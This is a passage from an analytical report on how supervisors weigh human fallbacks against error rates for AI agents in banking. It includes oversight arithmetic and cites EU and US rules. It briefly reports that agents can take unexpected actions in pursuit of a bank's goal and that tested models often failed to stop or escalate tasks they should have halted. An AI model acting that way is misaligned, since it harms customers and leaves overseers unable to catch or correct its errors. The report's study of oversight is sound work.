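- The kill switch has an owner on paper, and nobody has ever used it in production.
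- Staff correct individual mistakes without telling the people who could prevent the next one.

A firm can easily miss the last problem, because it has already repaid every customer who complained.

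## Does a good fallback matter more than a low error rate?

A bank that has repaid every customer who complained could argue that its fallback works and its error rate hardly matters. People often make a similar claim, that examiners care more about the fallback than about error-free performance.

Supervisors don't ask for error-free performance, so the claim is hard to dispute if read literally. The stronger version, that a good fallback matters more than a low error rate, would change how firms spend their money. A bank that accepted the stronger version might launch an agent that makes four times as many mistakes if its staff were good at correcting them.

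### What supervisors have written

No supervisor appears to have published a statement that a good fallback matters more than a low error rate. The closest is a remark by Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), at a banking summit in December 2025. He said the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong", according to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025). The law firm BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) adds that he reserved intervention for "egregious failures that are not dealt with". By that standard, a firm's response to a failure affects whether the FCA acts. But Rathi was talking about enforcement, and a regulator that doesn't punish every error can still care about the error rate.

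The FCA has since shown interest in both. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice and, according to Prickett (2026) in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, urged firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience. The FCA expects models to perform safely and consistently in real use, according to The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*.

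The clearest official statement against the claim is in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The checklist states that human oversight is "not a substitute for sound system design". If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS wants the institution to keep it out of production until the risks have been dealt with. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so it doesn't bind banks. It also doesn't define "frequent", so it's unclear whether an agent that escalates 8% of contacts by design would pass.

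US bank regulators don't rank fallbacks and error rates either. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), they describe comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. If the errors persistently exceed the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The regulators also warn that an accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misuses it. The guidance excludes AI agents, so none of this applies to them directly.

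Insurance regulators also ask about both. In the NAIC draft, they ask how an insurer tests its high-risk models for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination. They also ask for each model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any controls, so an insurer can't lower that rating by describing an excellent fallback.

The federal examiners' questions about kill switches and contingency plans show a strong interest in the fallback. But the sources in The Daily Record also described a central concern with keeping AI systems within what they are meant to do and access, which is about preventing failures rather than recovering from them.

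### What vendors and advisers say

CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* sorts examiners' questions into three failure modes: a system that reaches data it shouldn't, a system the bank can't shut down, and vendors with weaker governance than the bank. The list omits wrong answers to customers, but that doesn't necessarily mean examiners ignore accuracy. In *AI Risk Assessment Template*, Leung (2026) lists six parts of a risk assessment and warns that an assessment missing any of them "won't survive a regulatory exam." The six include human oversight, but also a scorecard completed before launch and triggers for monitoring.

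The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks can't fully validate a model whose behaviour changes after launch, and that examiners care about what happens to its outputs. This is a better reason to look beyond a model's test results, and it supports watching the system in use, which includes counting its errors.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best came closest to supporting the claim in his presentation to the NAIC working group. He said that a good predictive model in a badly run process can be riskier than a more sophisticated system that the firm controls properly. That seems right, but it is a rating agency analyst's view of what can happen, not a supervisor's policy. Ranking the fallback above a low error rate seems to reflect what bank advisers emphasize more than anything supervisors have written.

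### Reasons to put the fallback first

The fallback could matter more even if examiners don't rank the two. Testing never removes every error, and according to the Federal Reserve guidance, material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. A bank therefore needs a fallback at any error rate it can realistically achieve.

An outsider can also check a control with less work than an accuracy figure. To measure a 1% error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, an examiner would have to recheck about 6,100 decisions, which would take more than 800 hours at eight minutes each. The bank can plant 60 errors in the review queue in a day's work, and if staff catch 54, their true catch rate is probably between 80% and 95%. The difference in effort may help explain why examiners ask so much about controls, but it doesn't make controls more important. The planted-error test also checks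 only the reviewers, so it doesn't cover errors that the agent never escalates.

The third reason is that some errors can't be reversed. The bank can repay $180 but may never recover a wire transfer. This difference matters more as agents gain the ability to move money. Imsirovic cited research by the UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, which found that the number of servers offering tools for agents that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

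A fallback can prevent an irreversible error only if it comes before the action. The bank needs a trigger that holds the wire transfer until a person approves it, because even an excellent complaints team can act only after the money has been sent.

### Error rate and catch rate

Suppose the bank can choose between two agents. The accurate agent gets 1% of contacts wrong, and people catch 10% of those errors. The supervised agent gets 4% wrong, and people catch 90%. If m is the error rate and k is the share of errors that people catch, the share of contacts left wrong is

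m × (1 − k)

This gives 1% × 0.9 = 0.9% for the accurate agent and 4% × 0.1 = 0.4% for the supervised one. Out of 10,000 contacts a day, the accurate agent leaves 90 customers with a wrong result and the supervised agent leaves 40. The supervised agent is better as long as

4% × (1 − k) < 0.9%

k > 1 − 0.9/4 = 77.5%

That is a demanding catch rate. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right in only 45.5% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. If the bank's staff did no better, the supervised agent would leave 2.2% of contacts wrong, more than twice as many as the accurate agent would.

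k depends on what the agent escalates as well as on how good the reviewers are, because it covers all the agent's errors, including those in contacts it closes alone. Leaving aside errors that customers report, k = s × r, where s is the share of its errors that the agent escalates and r is the share of those that reviewers catch. Even if reviewers catch 90%, the agent has to escalate at least 86% of its errors for k to reach 77.5%. The models in *AgentAbstain* passed only 59% of the tasks they should have stopped. That test measured something slightly different, but it suggests that 86% would be hard to reach.

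The accurate agent in this comparison also has an unusually poor fallback. If the bank improved it to catch 50% of errors, the supervised agent's fallback would have to catch more than 87.5% to leave fewer errors. With equal catch rates, the accurate agent leaves fewer errors. The bank should therefore ask why it can't use the better fallback with the accurate agent.

### Harm and delay

These figures leave out the harm from mistakes that staff later correct. The cardholder is without her $180 until the correction, and may have paid an overdraft fee. Suppose an uncorrected error costs a customer $180, and a corrected one costs her $5 for each day she waits. The table shows the total harm from one day's 10,000 contacts. In the last two rows, 2% of each agent's errors are mistaken $5,000 wires that nobody can recover once sent, and staff take one day to correct the other errors they catch.

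| Situation | Accurate agent | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| All errors correctable, corrections take one day | $16,250 | $9,000 |
| All errors correctable, corrections take seven days | $16,550 | $19,800 |
| Some mistaken wires, staff check after payment | $25,925 | $48,820 |
| Some mistaken wires, staff check before payment | $24,925 | $12,820 |

The supervised agent loses its advantage once corrections take a little more than five days. Staff correct 360 of its mistakes from each day's contacts, compared with ten for the accurate agent, and all 360 customers have to wait. For wire transfers that can't be reversed, which agent does better depends on whether staff see the payment before or after it is sent.

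The ranking can also change if people catch the minor errors and miss the serious ones. The supervised agent leaves 40 errors and the accurate agent leaves 90, so the 40 do more damage in total if they are on average more than 2.25 times as harmful as the 90. This could happen if staff find most errors through complaints and the customers with the most to lose are the least able to complain.

### Errors that nobody notices

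A fallback can't correct an error if neither the agent nor anyone else recognises it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls it misleading to assume that automated systems will hand over unusual cases. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no way to escalate. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the UK's healthcare regulator criticised in 2018. In some cases the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Patients who are wrongly told that their symptoms are harmless have little reason to ask for a doctor.

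AI agents may make such errors harder to find. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent can take an unexpected action while pursuing the goal a bank gave it. Staff may not notice the resulting weakness as it happens, and the problems can compound as the agent keeps working.

A careful reviewer can miss discrimination when no individual case looks wrong, so someone has to compare the totals for each group. Suppose a lender's model approves 62% of applicants from one group and 50% from another group with similar finances, and each refusal cites a real weakness in the applicant's file. A reviewer who sees 20 files from each group would typically see about 12 approvals in one and 10 in the other, which looks like chance. After 1,000 files from each, the totals would be about 620 and 500, and chance would no longer be a plausible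 explanation.

Leung mentions a student loan company that settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million in July 2025 over disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group. The attorney general alleged that the lender's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. That rate may help predict who will repay, but perhaps neither a low error rate nor a good fallback would have protected the lender.

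### Laws that require accuracy

Some laws set standards for the system itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page on the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

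Article 15 requires both accuracy and resilience against errors and faults. A provider may achieve resilience partly through "backup or fail-safe plans", but can't use them to excuse poor accuracy. The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a minimum figure, so a provider might argue that 96% is appropriate where a person checks every refusal, and 99% where nobody does.

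Medical-device review can involve specific accuracy figures. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist's interpretation. Before the trial, the researchers set targets of detecting more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 82.5% of those without it. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Patients with a negative result come back for another test in a year, so the system's accuracy is their main protection until then.

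US credit law requires credit reporting companies to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a fair-lending law, instead forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and a good appeals process doesn't make a discriminatory refusal lawful.

Days after the Massachusetts settlement, the OCC told its examiners to stop checking banks for disparate impact. A bank that prepared only for its federal examiner could therefore miss a pattern that a state attorney general would pursue.

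### As the models improve

On an ordinary day, a more accurate model makes the fallback less valuable. Suppose the supervised agent's error rate falls from 4% to 0.5%. Reviewers then see an eighth as many mistakes, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that they will miss a larger share of them. But even if their catch rate halves, from 90% to 45%, the share of contacts left wrong falls from 0.4% to less than 0.3%. If the agent's error rate dropped below 0.4%, it would do better with no fallback than the original agent did with reviewers who caught 90% of its mistakes.

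But if a faulty update raises the error rate to 10% for a day, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors leave 100 of that day's 10,000 customers with a wrong result, while reviewers whose catch rate has fallen to 45% leave 550. Ordinary days produce too few errors for the bank to tell which kind of reviewers it has.

The cases in the queue also get harder as the agent learns to close the easier ones. If reviewers make more mistakes on these harder cases, the cost rule lowers the bank's escalation threshold. The agent then keeps more cases, and the reviewers get even less practice.

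The EDPS checklist includes ways to interrupt this cycle. Institutions can periodically test how staff decide without the system, and regularly insert simulated anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly staff respond. The EDPS also wants institutions to reconsider their oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. A bank whose agent improves should plant more simulated errors in the queue, because the agent's own mistakes no longer give reviewers enough practice.
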